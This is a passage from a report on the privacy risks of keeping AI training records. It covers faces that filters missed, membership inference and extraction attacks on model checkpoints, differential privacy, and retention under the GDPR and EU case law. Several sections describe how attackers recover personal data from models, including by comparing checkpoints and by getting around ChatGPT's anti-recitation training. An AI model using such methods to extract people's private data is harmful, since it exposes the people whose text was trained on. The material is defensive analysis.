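CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by running a face detector over every image. Their download tool blurs the detected faces unless the user turns the blurring off. Hong and colleagues checked 100,000 images with a second detector, made by Amazon. After discarding drawings and false alarms, they had 854 images of human faces in which the original detector had found none. That is less than 1% of the sample, but the full collection has 12.8 billion images, and they estimate that the original detector missed faces in 100 to 119 million of them. Most of the missed faces were small and hard to recognise, though some were clear.

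Text filters have a different weakness. They mostly look for patterns, such as the form of an email address, so they can miss a sentence saying that the only dentist in a named village is being treated for alcoholism. Anyone who lives there would know who the dentist is. The software that Hong and colleagues used also wrongly flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers. Tightening such a filter would remove useful text along with the personal details.

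The worked example has 3.33×10¹³ tokens. Even a very good text filter that let through only one email address per million tokens would leave about 33 million addresses in the stored data.

No filter can predict what people will later take down. Every image link in CommonPool worked when its creators assembled it, but two years later 21.4% of the links in the sample failed. Many pages had disappeared, and in 19% of the failures the site refused access. Anyone who had downloaded the collection in 2023 could still have the pictures behind the failed links. A retention duty that covered raw data would have the same effect, since an embarrassing post that someone deleted in the second year would stay in the archive until the tenth.

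### User conversations and contractors' work

Most training data, by volume, comes from the web and is used for pretraining. Later stages use much smaller datasets, some of which contain people's conversations with chatbots. For example, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the later training of OLMo 2 used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

Fewer people appear in a set of chatbot conversations than in a copy of the web, but exposure can harm each of them more. Unlike people who post on a public forum, people who ask a chatbot about a rash, a debt or a divorce usually don't expect strangers to read what they write. A commercial developer may also know which account each conversation came from. Even if it removes the name, a long series of questions from one account can include enough details, such as a job, a town and an illness, to identify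 the person.

The records can also expose the contractors who write and grade training examples. Files on their work may show who wrote each answer, how long it took and how reviewers rated it, which amounts to a personnel record. There seems to be no public audit of these files like the one of CommonPool, so this risk is inferred from what the work involves. However, the exposed Scale AI documents show that suppliers can handle such material carelessly.

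### What a single checkpoint can reveal

Some training data survives in a model's weights after the data itself is deleted. A model has memorised a training example if it retains the example closely enough to reproduce it. How much this matters depends on how common the text is. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) accounts for this by defining a string as "k-eidetic memorised" if an attacker can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. The value of k may be one for a private phone number but is very high for a famous quotation.

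In an extraction attack, the attacker recovers training text from a model, typically by entering the beginning of a document and collecting the model's continuations. Membership inference aims only to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, but that can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, proof that someone's record was in the data discloses their diagnosis.

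Researchers usually score membership inference by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

Large models leak little by this measure. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints and a public data order. They took the checkpoint at step 97,000 of 143,000 and compared text used before that step with text used after it. Because the data were in random order, the two groups differed only in whether the model had been trained on them yet. The attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than chance.

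Earlier research had reported much better scores, largely because of flawed tests. In one popular benchmark, the training texts were from before 2017 and the comparison texts were from after 2023. Without using the model, a simple classifier could identify 94.7% of the training texts from their wording, while wrongly flagging 5% of the comparison texts.

Shi and colleagues matched their texts carefully and tried 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best average score was 0.68. The attack that reached this score without labelled examples simply compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. It scored only 0.59 on pretraining text, and much of its success came from a set of school mathematics problems. Average scores rose as the models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off.

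Stronger attacks are expensive because the attacker must train many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. Al Sahili and colleagues cite work that ran this attack on models of up to a billion parameters and found that it can succeed, but only by a small margin when the model has seen each text only once. Almost no attacker could afford to train the reference models for a model the size of the worked example.

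User conversations may be less safe than web text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that fine-tuned models are consistently more vulnerable than large pretrained ones. This is likely because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small set of examples. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences they saw to the type of data rather than the stage of training, so the question isn't settled. Since the conversations are so sensitive, a developer would be wise to assume they are more exposed than web text.

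### The few documents that do leak

An average near 0.5 can hide a small number of people whose details a model reproduces word for word. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested for such cases with 500 documents from Pythia's training data, each containing a real email address or telephone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before each address or number and collected 32 continuations. As a control, he repeated the test with unrelated text to exclude details that the model produces in any context.

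The largest model (6.9 billion parameters) reproduced the exact address or number for 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%) and did not produce it in the control. Maricato found that, on the same family of models, using sampled text for membership inference did not significantly improve on a classifier that worked without the model, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed all 83 documents.

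The address or number leaked from 35.8% of the documents in which it followed computer code and 12.1% of those in which it followed ordinary prose. The overall rate rose with model size, starting at 5.6% for a model with 410 million parameters. Removing duplicate documents before training, a standard precaution, made no measurable difference.

These rates do not apply to web pages in general, because all 500 documents contained an address or a number and the attacker already had the text leading up to it. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered about half of their test passages from another open model, but those passages came from a contest, so that figure isn't a general rate either. Both experiments used open models far smaller than the one in the worked example, which has about 70 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in Maricato's test. The trend suggests that a larger model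 would memorise more, while better filtering and fewer repeated documents would reduce memorisation.

A stolen checkpoint is probably easier to attack than the commercial service built on it. A service can limit the number of queries, and developers train their products to avoid reciting private text. Al Sahili and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers had to get around this training to extract more from ChatGPT. A thief with a pretraining checkpoint would face neither obstacle and could also read the exact probability of every token. Whether European law treats the weights themselves as personal data also depends partly on how easily private text can be extracted from them.

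### Why a series of checkpoints can reveal more

Models forget some of what they learn. A model might be able to recite a phone number shortly after training on it at step 200,000 but not by step one million. A thief with only the final checkpoint would not get the number. In the worked example, however, the records always include a checkpoint saved within 1,000 steps after the model trained on the number.

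Checkpoints also show when the model learned something. Two successive checkpoints differ by the sum of the updates made between them. An attacker can test a text on both. If the later checkpoint predicts the text much better, but doesn't improve as much on comparable texts, the text was probably in the training data used between the two.

Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint would help with the main difficulty of membership inference, which is that a model can assign a text high probability merely because the text is easy to predict. The earlier checkpoint is nearly the same model, but trained without one segment of the data. It gives the attacker some of the benefit of reference models without training them.

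The effect may still be small, because a segment in the worked example contains 33.3 billion tokens and one document among them barely changes the weights. No published experiment seems to have measured how much the whole series of checkpoints adds to an attack on a large language model. Wang and colleagues used a saved checkpoint to build a fair test, but they ran the attacks on one checkpoint at a time.

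Whatever the average effect, it is unlikely to fall equally on everyone in the data. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, score each example at each step of training:

GNQ = gᵀS⁻¹g

Here g is the example's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights, and S summarises the gradients of the other examples. The score is high if the example pushes in a direction that few others do. The paper proves an upper limit on how much the final model can reveal about whether an example was in the training data. This limit rises with the sum of the example's scores over all steps, so people with unusual records are the most exposed.

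A developer could calculate these scores during training with little extra computation and use them to find the examples most in need of removal. The developer should then be careful with the list, because a thief could use it to find the same examples.

### Measuring the difference with differential privacy

Differential privacy makes the comparison between one checkpoint and many precise. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an additional record, say yours. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes S,

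Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much your record can change the probability of anything an attacker might observe. At ε = 0.1, your record can raise a probability by at most about 10%. At ε = 1, it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and at ε = 8 by up to almost 3,000, where the formal guarantee provides very little protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding these limits.

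The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the software calculates a gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any that exceed a set length, to limit each example's influence. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights.

Each step uses up some privacy, and the standard analysis adds up the loss. If every one of k steps has privacy loss ε, the simplest total is kε. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, gives a tighter formula, known as advanced composition:

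ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

The δ′ is a further small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.01 per step and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the totals are as follows.

| Steps | Simple sum | Advanced composition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

Both calculations assume that the attacker sees the model after every step. For a developer that releases only the finished model this is far too pessimistic, but for one that keeps a full archive and loses it, the assumption is close to the truth. (Even that thief would see less than the analysis assumes, because the archive would not hold a model for every step.)

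A full series of checkpoints reveals at least as much as the final model alone, because an attacker who has every checkpoint can ignore all but the last. How much more the series reveals is an open question.

Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, studied training problems whose loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it forms a smooth valley with one lowest point. They showed that if the intermediate models stay hidden, each step that uses a person's record adds a fixed amount to the privacy loss, while each noisy step that doesn't use it reduces the total. The total therefore approaches a ceiling, however long training lasts, and records used early are better protected than those used near the end. This result doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex.

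Experiments on neural networks support the same conclusion. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) attacked models trained with DP-SGD, using only the final version of each model. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, the standard analysis guaranteed a leak of at most ε = 8. Their best attack demonstrated a leak equivalent to only 2.1, though a better attack might find more. Their shortcut for estimating the leak in advance, which treats the model as if it were linear, gave 6.0. The corresponding factors, e^ε, are about 8 for the attack and almost 3,000 for the standard analysis.

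Deleting the intermediate checkpoints does not always improve privacy. Annamalai proved this by constructing a loss function that makes each update encode what the earlier models had revealed, so the final model leaks exactly as much as the whole series. The function is non-convex, like those used to train neural networks. No developer would train with this function, but its existence means that nobody can prove that hiding the earlier models improves privacy for every non-convex loss function.

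In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) narrowed the question of whether hiding the intermediate models improves privacy. They let a hypothetical attacker choose the gradient that a record contributes. If that gradient enters at every step, hiding the models doesn't improve privacy. If it enters only at some steps and the batches are small relative to the noise, they found strong evidence that hiding helps, though less than in the convex case. With large batches, hiding may not help, at least against an attacker who can also shape the loss function.

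Pretraining a language model looks more like the case where a record is used at only some steps, since most documents are used once or a few times. But pretraining batches are also very large, so these results don't predict how much deleting checkpoints would help.

Developers do not train most frontier models with DP-SGD. Cebere and colleagues note that training a large network from scratch this way typically produces either a weak privacy guarantee or a much less useful model. Without the noise that DP-SGD adds, a model has no such guarantee, however many checkpoints the developer keeps. For these models, the theory shows only that additional checkpoints may reveal more and cannot reveal less, and there is no measured figure for the difference.

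A developer that does use DP-SGD needs to be careful about which ε it quotes. The standard value still holds if a thief takes every checkpoint, but a lower estimate that assumes the intermediate models are hidden would stop applying once someone copied the archive.

### Logs that quote training examples

An ordinary run log is a list of numbers that reveals nothing about the people in the training data, but it becomes a privacy problem when engineers add text to it. An engineer investigating a sudden jump in the loss, for instance, may print the batch that caused it. Error messages may also include the document that crashed the software, and reinforcement learning logs often store the model's answers with whole prompts, some of which may come from users.

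Alnasir (2026), in *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows*, warns life scientists that logs and checkpoints may contain sensitive information, and advises them to restrict access to these records and set retention periods. He has genetic and clinical data in mind. Nobody appears to have counted how often the logs of large language models quote the models' training data.

A developer might remove a person's details from its dataset and forget that an engineer had pasted a page containing them into a log months earlier. A retention duty that covered "logs" without defining them would then require the developer to keep the pasted text for years. Engineers could avoid this by recording a document's number instead of its text. They could still look up the original for as long as the dataset existed, and an auditor would still have everything needed to check the compute total.

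Logs and cluster accounts also contain personal data about the developer's staff. They show which engineer started each job, at what hour, and how often it failed. Ten years of these records would amount to a detailed history of a person's working life. An auditor doesn't need the names to add up chip-hours.

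## Data-protection limits on how long records may be kept

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets no fixed limit on how long training data may be kept. Its storage limitation principle leaves each company to set its own period and justify it. A data-protection officer, who advises a company on this law, would ask of each class of training record whether it contains personal data, why the company wants to keep it, which legal ground allows that, how long the need lasts, and what happens when someone asks for their data to be erased. The GDPR also applies to many developers outside Europe, because it covers processing connected with services they offer to people in the EU.

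### Personal data in the record

Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if they could be singled out by means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Compute totals, learning-rate schedules and loss figures are not personal data. Cluster accounts are personal data as long as they show which engineer started which job. The token data is also personal data because it contains names, addresses and résumés, and so is any log into which an engineer has pasted a page of it.

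Regulators have disagreed about whether model checkpoints contain personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model stores none, because its weights record only statistical relations between fragments of words. That December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both "insignificant", given the means reasonably likely to be used. France's regulator, CNIL, concludes in *AI system development* (2026) that most models trained on personal data come under the GDPR.

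An archive of checkpoints would be unlikely to pass that test, because Maricato recovered real contact details even from a fairly small open model. CNIL accepts that access limits and output filters can sometimes take a finished system outside the GDPR, but a checkpoint stored on disk has no output filter. Models can also lose memorized data as training continues, so finding no personal data in the final checkpoint would not rule it out in the other 999. The data-protection officer should treat the whole series as personal data unless tests on those checkpoints show otherwise.

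The same opinion gives developers a reason to keep some records. When a developer claims that its model is anonymous, regulators look at its documentation of how it limited personal data and tested the model against extraction. A developer that had deleted all of this documentation would find its claim hard to defend. Reports on the filtering and the tests would normally be enough, and they need not contain much personal data.

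### Audit as a separate purpose

A company has to define its purpose for processing personal data before it starts, and the definition can't be too broad. For a general-purpose model, CNIL rejects "the development and improvement of an AI system" and asks the company to state the type of model and what it will be able to do. Training a language model to answer questions and write code would be specific enough.

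*Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (CNIL, 2024) discusses audits under product maintenance, alongside bias measurement and performance checks that protect the people a system affects. Whether an audit fits that purpose depends on what the auditor is checking. A compute audit lets an outsider check a claim about how the developer made the model, which is not maintenance, so a careful data-protection officer would record it as a separate purpose.

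If the developer did not tell people it would keep their data for audits, it has to carry out the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, unless those people consented or a law authorises the new use. The factors CNIL lists are the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the developer collected the data, the type of data, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. An audit archive is closely linked to training, and the consequences should be mild if nobody reads the text for its content. The context is a bigger obstacle, particularly for chatbot conversations, because users did not expect an inspector to read them.

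It is much simpler to name the audit, and how long the data will stay in the archive, in the privacy notice before collection begins. For data from the web, where the developer cannot contact most people, CNIL generally accepts a notice on the company's website.

### The legal basis

Each purpose for keeping personal data needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. For audit records, the realistic options are a legal obligation, under Article 6(1)(c), and the legitimate interests of the developer or someone else, under Article 6(1)(f).

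A retention statute can create a legal obligation that justifies keeping personal data, but under Article 6(3) of the GDPR it must be EU or member state law. The statute must also define the purpose, serve a public interest and be proportionate to its aim. The New York, Illinois and California laws therefore don't provide this legal basis in Europe, even if they bind a developer at home. The Code of Practice doesn't either, because signing it is voluntary.

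The EU AI Act is EU law and so can create a legal obligation that justifies keeping personal data, but its documentation duties do not require a developer to keep 133 terabytes of other people's text. CNIL accepts legal obligation as a basis for developing AI systems only in exceptional cases, where the obligation is "sufficiently precise". A future statute would give developers a firm basis if it listed the records to keep, the retention period and the recipients, as Article 6(3) of the GDPR expressly allows. If it required only "adequate records", developers would not know whether it covered raw data.

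Without such a statute, the developer has to rely on legitimate interests. Under the EDPB's test, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The developer must then show that a less intrusive method would not serve the interest and that the rights of the people in the data don't override it. An archive kept in case somebody wants an audit looks speculative. A developer that has agreed to an inspection by a named body has a real interest, but it would still have to explain why a summary or a sample would not be enough.

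The choice of legal basis also affects whether people can object to the processing. Article 21 gives them that right when the company relies on legitimate interests, but not when it relies on a legal obligation. If someone objects, the company must stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue.

Health details, religious beliefs, political opinions and other special categories of data need a further justification under Article 9. The EDPB cites the 2023 judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, in which the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the Article 9 prohibition, unless an exception applies. A collection of 33 trillion tokens certainly contains a sensitive item. The most plausible exception for a retention duty is Article 9(2)(g),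 which requires a law serving a substantial public interest, with specific safeguards for the people concerned. A statute written to satisfy only Article 6 would not meet this requirement.

### How long is necessary

Article 5(1)(e) contains the storage limitation principle, and Article 5(1)(c) limits the amount of personal data to what the purpose requires. (The English version of CNIL's guidance cites Article 5(1)(d) for the time limit, but that provision deals with accuracy.)

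CNIL expects the developer to set a retention period for the development phase in advance, typically a few weeks to several months, and to justify it. Once engineers no longer need the data for their daily work, the developer should in principle delete it. But CNIL accepts that keeping data longer may be justified when it makes audits possible and "general data information", such as documentation or statistics about the data, could not achieve a similar result.

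A developer that retains training data for an audit may keep only what the audit needs. It must store that data physically or logically apart from the working training data, restrict access to authorised staff, and strengthen the archive's security. Under these conditions, the retention period can run from a few months to several years if the data poses little risk to people. CNIL does not allow developers to renew it indefinitely by starting one development or maintenance cycle after another. It also wants them to track the extracts that engineers copy elsewhere so that these are deleted on time too.

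A compute audit meets part of this standard. Documentation can't prove a token count, and a re-run needs the original data, about 133 gigabytes per segment in the worked example. There is therefore a reasonable argument for keeping all the raw data until the inspector has picked segments at random, and the picked segments until the re-run is finished. If the training run ended in March 2027, and the inspector picked segments in June and finished in September, the developer would struggle to justify keeping the other segments after June, or any of the data after September, unless a dispute had arisen. The developer also could not keep the data indefinitely if the inspector never came.

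CNIL has since described the rule more generously in *AI and GDPR* (2025), which allows longer retention of training data if the developer justifies the retention and secures the data. This applies especially to databases that took significant scientific and financial investment and sometimes become research standards. Although a developer's web data may well have been expensive to prepare, the example concerns datasets with a continuing scientific use, and applying it to a sealed archive of user conversations would be a stretch.

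The GDPR also allows longer storage for public-interest archives, scientific or historical research, and statistics. A private archive kept to establish what one company did is unlikely to fit any of these, although a public research body that received part of it might have a better case.

### Requests for erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their data erased if, for example, the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or received a successful objection from them. The company may keep data it needs to comply with an obligation under EU or member-state law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A developer facing a copyright suit could use the exception for legal claims to keep the disputed text. A developer that only expected to be sued some day would have a weak case for keeping everything. An American court order, such as the one covering ChatGPT's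 logs, does not satisfy the exception for legal obligations, but the exception for legal claims may apply.

A developer that keeps audit data voluntarily is therefore more exposed to erasure requests than one that keeps it under a precise European statute. The developer may be able to answer a request by saying that it cannot find the person. CNIL does not expect a company to collect more personal data just to answer, but people can offer a name, an image or a pseudonym to help with the search.

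According to CNIL, a developer that still holds the training data should by default retrain a model in response to a valid request concerning it, possibly in batches and within three months. If the developer shows that retraining would be disproportionate, it can use output filters instead. Given the cost of its training run, the developer in the worked example could probably show this. A developer that had deleted the data would not have to make the argument, so the guidance gives companies some reason to delete early.

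Erasing personal data also makes the records weaker evidence. If the developer has handed over a hash of a segment and later deletes one person's page from that segment, the file no longer matches the hash. A re-run might still land within the inspector's tolerance, since one page is a tiny part of a segment, but the inspector would have to trust the developer's account of what was deleted. A signed record of each deletion, giving the document's number and the date but not the document's contents, would help. If an inspector or custodian already has a copy of the data, the developer must normally tell them about the erasure.

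### When a retention law is itself unlawful

A statute that orders developers to keep data can itself break EU law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, and any law that limits these rights must be necessary and proportionate and leave their essence intact. The Court of Justice has applied these requirements to compulsory retention in a series of cases about telephone and internet records.

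A 2006 EU directive made telecom companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years, so that police could investigate serious crime. The Court of Justice struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The Court objected that the directive covered every type of record and practically everyone in Europe, including people with no conceivable link to a crime. The directive also set no objective criterion for choosing a retention period between six months and two years, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The Court also found the security rules too weak, because they did not guarantee that companies would irreversibly destroy the data when the retention period ended or keep it inside the EU.

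The day after the judgment, the Swedish operator Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop retaining the data and erase what it had. The regulator ordered it to resume because Sweden's own law was still in force. Tele2 challenged the order, and in 2016 the Court held that EU law also forbids national laws that require this kind of general retention. Over the following years, governments tested how much of their retention rules they could keep.

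| Case | What the law required | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | Sweden: records of all users, for six months | Unlawful; targeted retention against serious crime allowed |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | France and Belgium: records of all users, for a year | General retention allowed only for a limited time, under independent review, against a serious and genuine threat to national security |
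| *SpaceNet* (2022) | Germany: location data for four weeks, most other records for ten | Unlawful despite the short periods |
| *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024) | France: internet addresses and the matching identities, to trace copyright infringement | Allowed if companies keep the types of data strictly apart, so that nobody can build a picture of a person's private life |

A statute that made every developer above 10²⁶ operations keep all its training data for ten years would cover almost anyone whose words had reached the public web, as well as the model's users, although none of them had any connection with a breach of AI rules. The period would be five times the longest one in the 2006 directive, and it would apply equally to a cake recipe and a medical history. If the statute simply told developers to "retain" the data, it would also lack rules on access, security and destruction.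 The directive excluded the content of messages, which was why the Court thought the essence of private life survived, but this statute would cover the content of users' conversations with a chatbot.

The statute's defenders could reasonably reply that the telecom judgments interpret a different law, and that phone records show where private individuals went and whom they called, whereas much training text was already public. The police would not be searching the archive for suspects. Every token counts towards the compute total, while most phone records have nothing to do with any crime. The Court has also accepted long retention of narrow data. In *Manni* (2017) it refused to recognise a general right for former company directors to have their names removed from a public register, even years after the company had closed, because third parties might still need to know who had run it.

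These arguments might persuade judges to review the statute less strictly, but they don't show that it is necessary. An inspector has to count the tokens and run some of them again, but doesn't need to know who the people in the text are. If developers can hand over hashes during training and submit to re-runs soon afterwards, keeping everybody's raw text for ten years goes well beyond what the check requires. A blanket duty would therefore probably fail. A duty would have a much better chance if it covered specified records, lasted only until an inspector had finished, and required independent approval before anyone opened the records and proof of their destruction afterwards.

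If the statute requiring an archive is invalid, the developer is exposed because it loses the legal obligation that justified keeping the records. Only the Court of Justice can annul an EU law, but a national court has to set aside a national law that conflicts with EU law. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice did not let national courts keep an unlawful retention duty in force for a transitional period. Drafters can reduce this risk by recording in the statute's preparatory documents why each class of record is necessary and why a lighter measure would fail.

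### Hashed, encrypted and pseudonymised copies

Pseudonymisation means replacing names and similar details with codes and keeping the key that links codes to people in a separate place. In the leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they deserved compensation. It sent some of the comments to Deloitte, an outside audit firm, under codes that only the SRB could match to names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them about sharing data with Deloitte.

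According to *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (CJEU, 2025), the Court's press release, pseudonymised data may stop being personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people it concerns. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people who had submitted comments who would receive their data, because that duty depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments, and it could identify who wrote them. The data may still be personal for the organisation that holds the key even if the recipient can't identify anyone, according to a summary of the judgment in eucrim, a European law journal. The ruling applies the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data matches the GDPR's.

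Storage limitation still applies to a developer that replaces the names in its archive with codes and keeps the key. The developer also has to mention an expected auditor in its privacy notice, even if the auditor will see only the codes. An auditor without the key may have fewer duties, but probably not if the archive contains ordinary web text, because searching online for a distinctive sentence may reveal its author in seconds. A developer that wants to pseudonymise the text has to do so before training, because changing it afterwards would mean that a re-run no longer used the same tokens.

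An encrypted copy remains personal data for whoever holds the key, and the GDPR treats encryption as a security measure, not as deletion. Destroying every key comes closer to deletion, because nobody can then read the copy. A custodian with no key might argue, following *EDPS v SRB*, that it holds no personal data. But if it stores the copy on the developer's behalf, it is safer to sign the contract and accept the security duties that the GDPR imposes on such service providers. An inspector who can demand the key under agreed conditions has an even weaker argument, because in *Breyer* (2016) the Court held that a visitor's internet address can be personal data for a website operator that can legally get the visitor's identity from the internet provider.

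How much a hash reveals about a person depends on what was hashed. There are only ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches, so hashing a phone number does little to hide it. Nobody could guess the contents of a 133-gigabyte segment, so its hash discloses nothing about any person in it. A hash of a single document falls between these extremes. Anyone who already has the document can hash it and confirm that the developer trained on it, which might itself be revealing. Adding a secret random value to the document before hashing prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

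| Copy | Position of the developer | Position of an outsider without the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text with names replaced by codes | Personal data | Personal data if the text itself gives people away |
| Encrypted text | Personal data while a key exists | Possibly not personal data, unless the outsider can lawfully get the key |
| Hash of a phone number or email address | Personal data | Usually personal data, because guessing works |
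| Hash of one document | Personal data if it can be linked to a person | Depends on whether the outsider could have the document |
| Hash of a whole segment or checkpoint | Very probably not personal data | Very probably not personal data |

The last row is based on the general test, not on a ruling about such files. Under that test, a developer could keep hashes of large files for ten years with little difficulty under the GDPR, even after deleting the data that was hashed. Hashing smaller units would limit how much of the record is affected when one page has to be deleted, but those hashes are closer to personal data.

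### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been law since July 2026, but the part on data protection has not passed. Under the original plan, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes it, information would no longer count as personal data for a company without reasonable means of identifying the person. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) quotes Wiewiórowski's warning that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

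The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can start only after that. In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Retention policies should therefore not treat the text as final.

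*Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, reports that the Council would leave the definition of personal data unchanged and add an Article 25a. Under that article, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party who can't identify the person, but would become personal data again if that party passed it to someone who can. Companies that process data on another's behalf would always stay under the GDPR, so a custodian storing an archive for a developer would not benefit from the article.

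The Council's text would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. It is unclear whether an archive kept for inspectors counts as development or operation. If it does, the text would let people object to the processing of their data whatever its legal basis, so a retention statute would no longer prevent objections as it does today.

The proposed rule on sensitive data could cause more trouble for audits. Sensitive data, such as health details, could remain in training data only as an incidental residue. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, including inspectors. A developer that searched its archive before an inspection might therefore have to remove any it found, and the archive would no longer match the hashes the developer had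 handed over.

The Council would require a theft of records to be reported to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and would extend the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The reported changes would leave Article 5(1)(e), which sets the basic limit on storage, as it is.

### California and China

Like the GDPR, California's Consumer Privacy Act requires a business to tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it will decide, and bars it from keeping the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. The Act excludes much publicly available information, so it gives little protection to people whose information appears in scraped web data, but it does cover user conversations. The right to deletion applies to information that the business collected from the person, and it gives way to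 legal obligations, including those in California law. A state retention duty would therefore override a deletion request under the Act, but it would not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. Since 2025 the Act has specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which brings California fairly close to the EDPB's position on checkpoints.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies to keep personal information for the shortest time necessary, unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The state can therefore set its own exceptions, and no Chinese court can strike down a national statute for requiring too much retention. The law does not recognize legitimate interests as a general legal basis for processing personal information, so a developer that wanted to keep conversations for a voluntary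 audit would usually need consent. Where a statutory retention period has not ended, or deletion is technically difficult, the company may only store and secure the data. This would allow it to keep a sealed archive but not to open the archive for an inspector.

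## When courts order records kept or handed over

If a developer keeps training records for a regulator, anyone who later sues the developer may be able to get them. In American civil cases, each side has to give the other relevant material before trial, in a stage called discovery. A judge can refuse a request if the cost of complying is out of proportion to the material's value, and the law protects a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers. But the law has no general exception for files that a company keeps only because a regulator told it to.

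A company's duty to keep evidence can begin before anyone files a lawsuit. Under a 2001 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York, it begins when the company knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to future litigation. From then on, the company has to suspend routine deletion of that material. If it loses electronic records and the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to cure the harm. If the judge finds that the company probably meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company. A developer that deleted its checkpoints before any dispute was foreseeable would face neither penalty.

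A preservation order forbids a party to delete specified material. A protective order limits who may read the material a party hands over and how they may use it. Courts can also require de-identification, which removes or masks names and other identifying details.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The main test of these rules so far concerns a model's usage records rather than its training records. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a judicial panel later combined that case with similar ones in a federal court in New York. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which are stored conversations, to find out how often the model repeated their articles.

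In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused the plaintiffs' request for "wholesale preservation" of the logs. She also asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May the company still had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied from that day on, even to chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws required it to erase.

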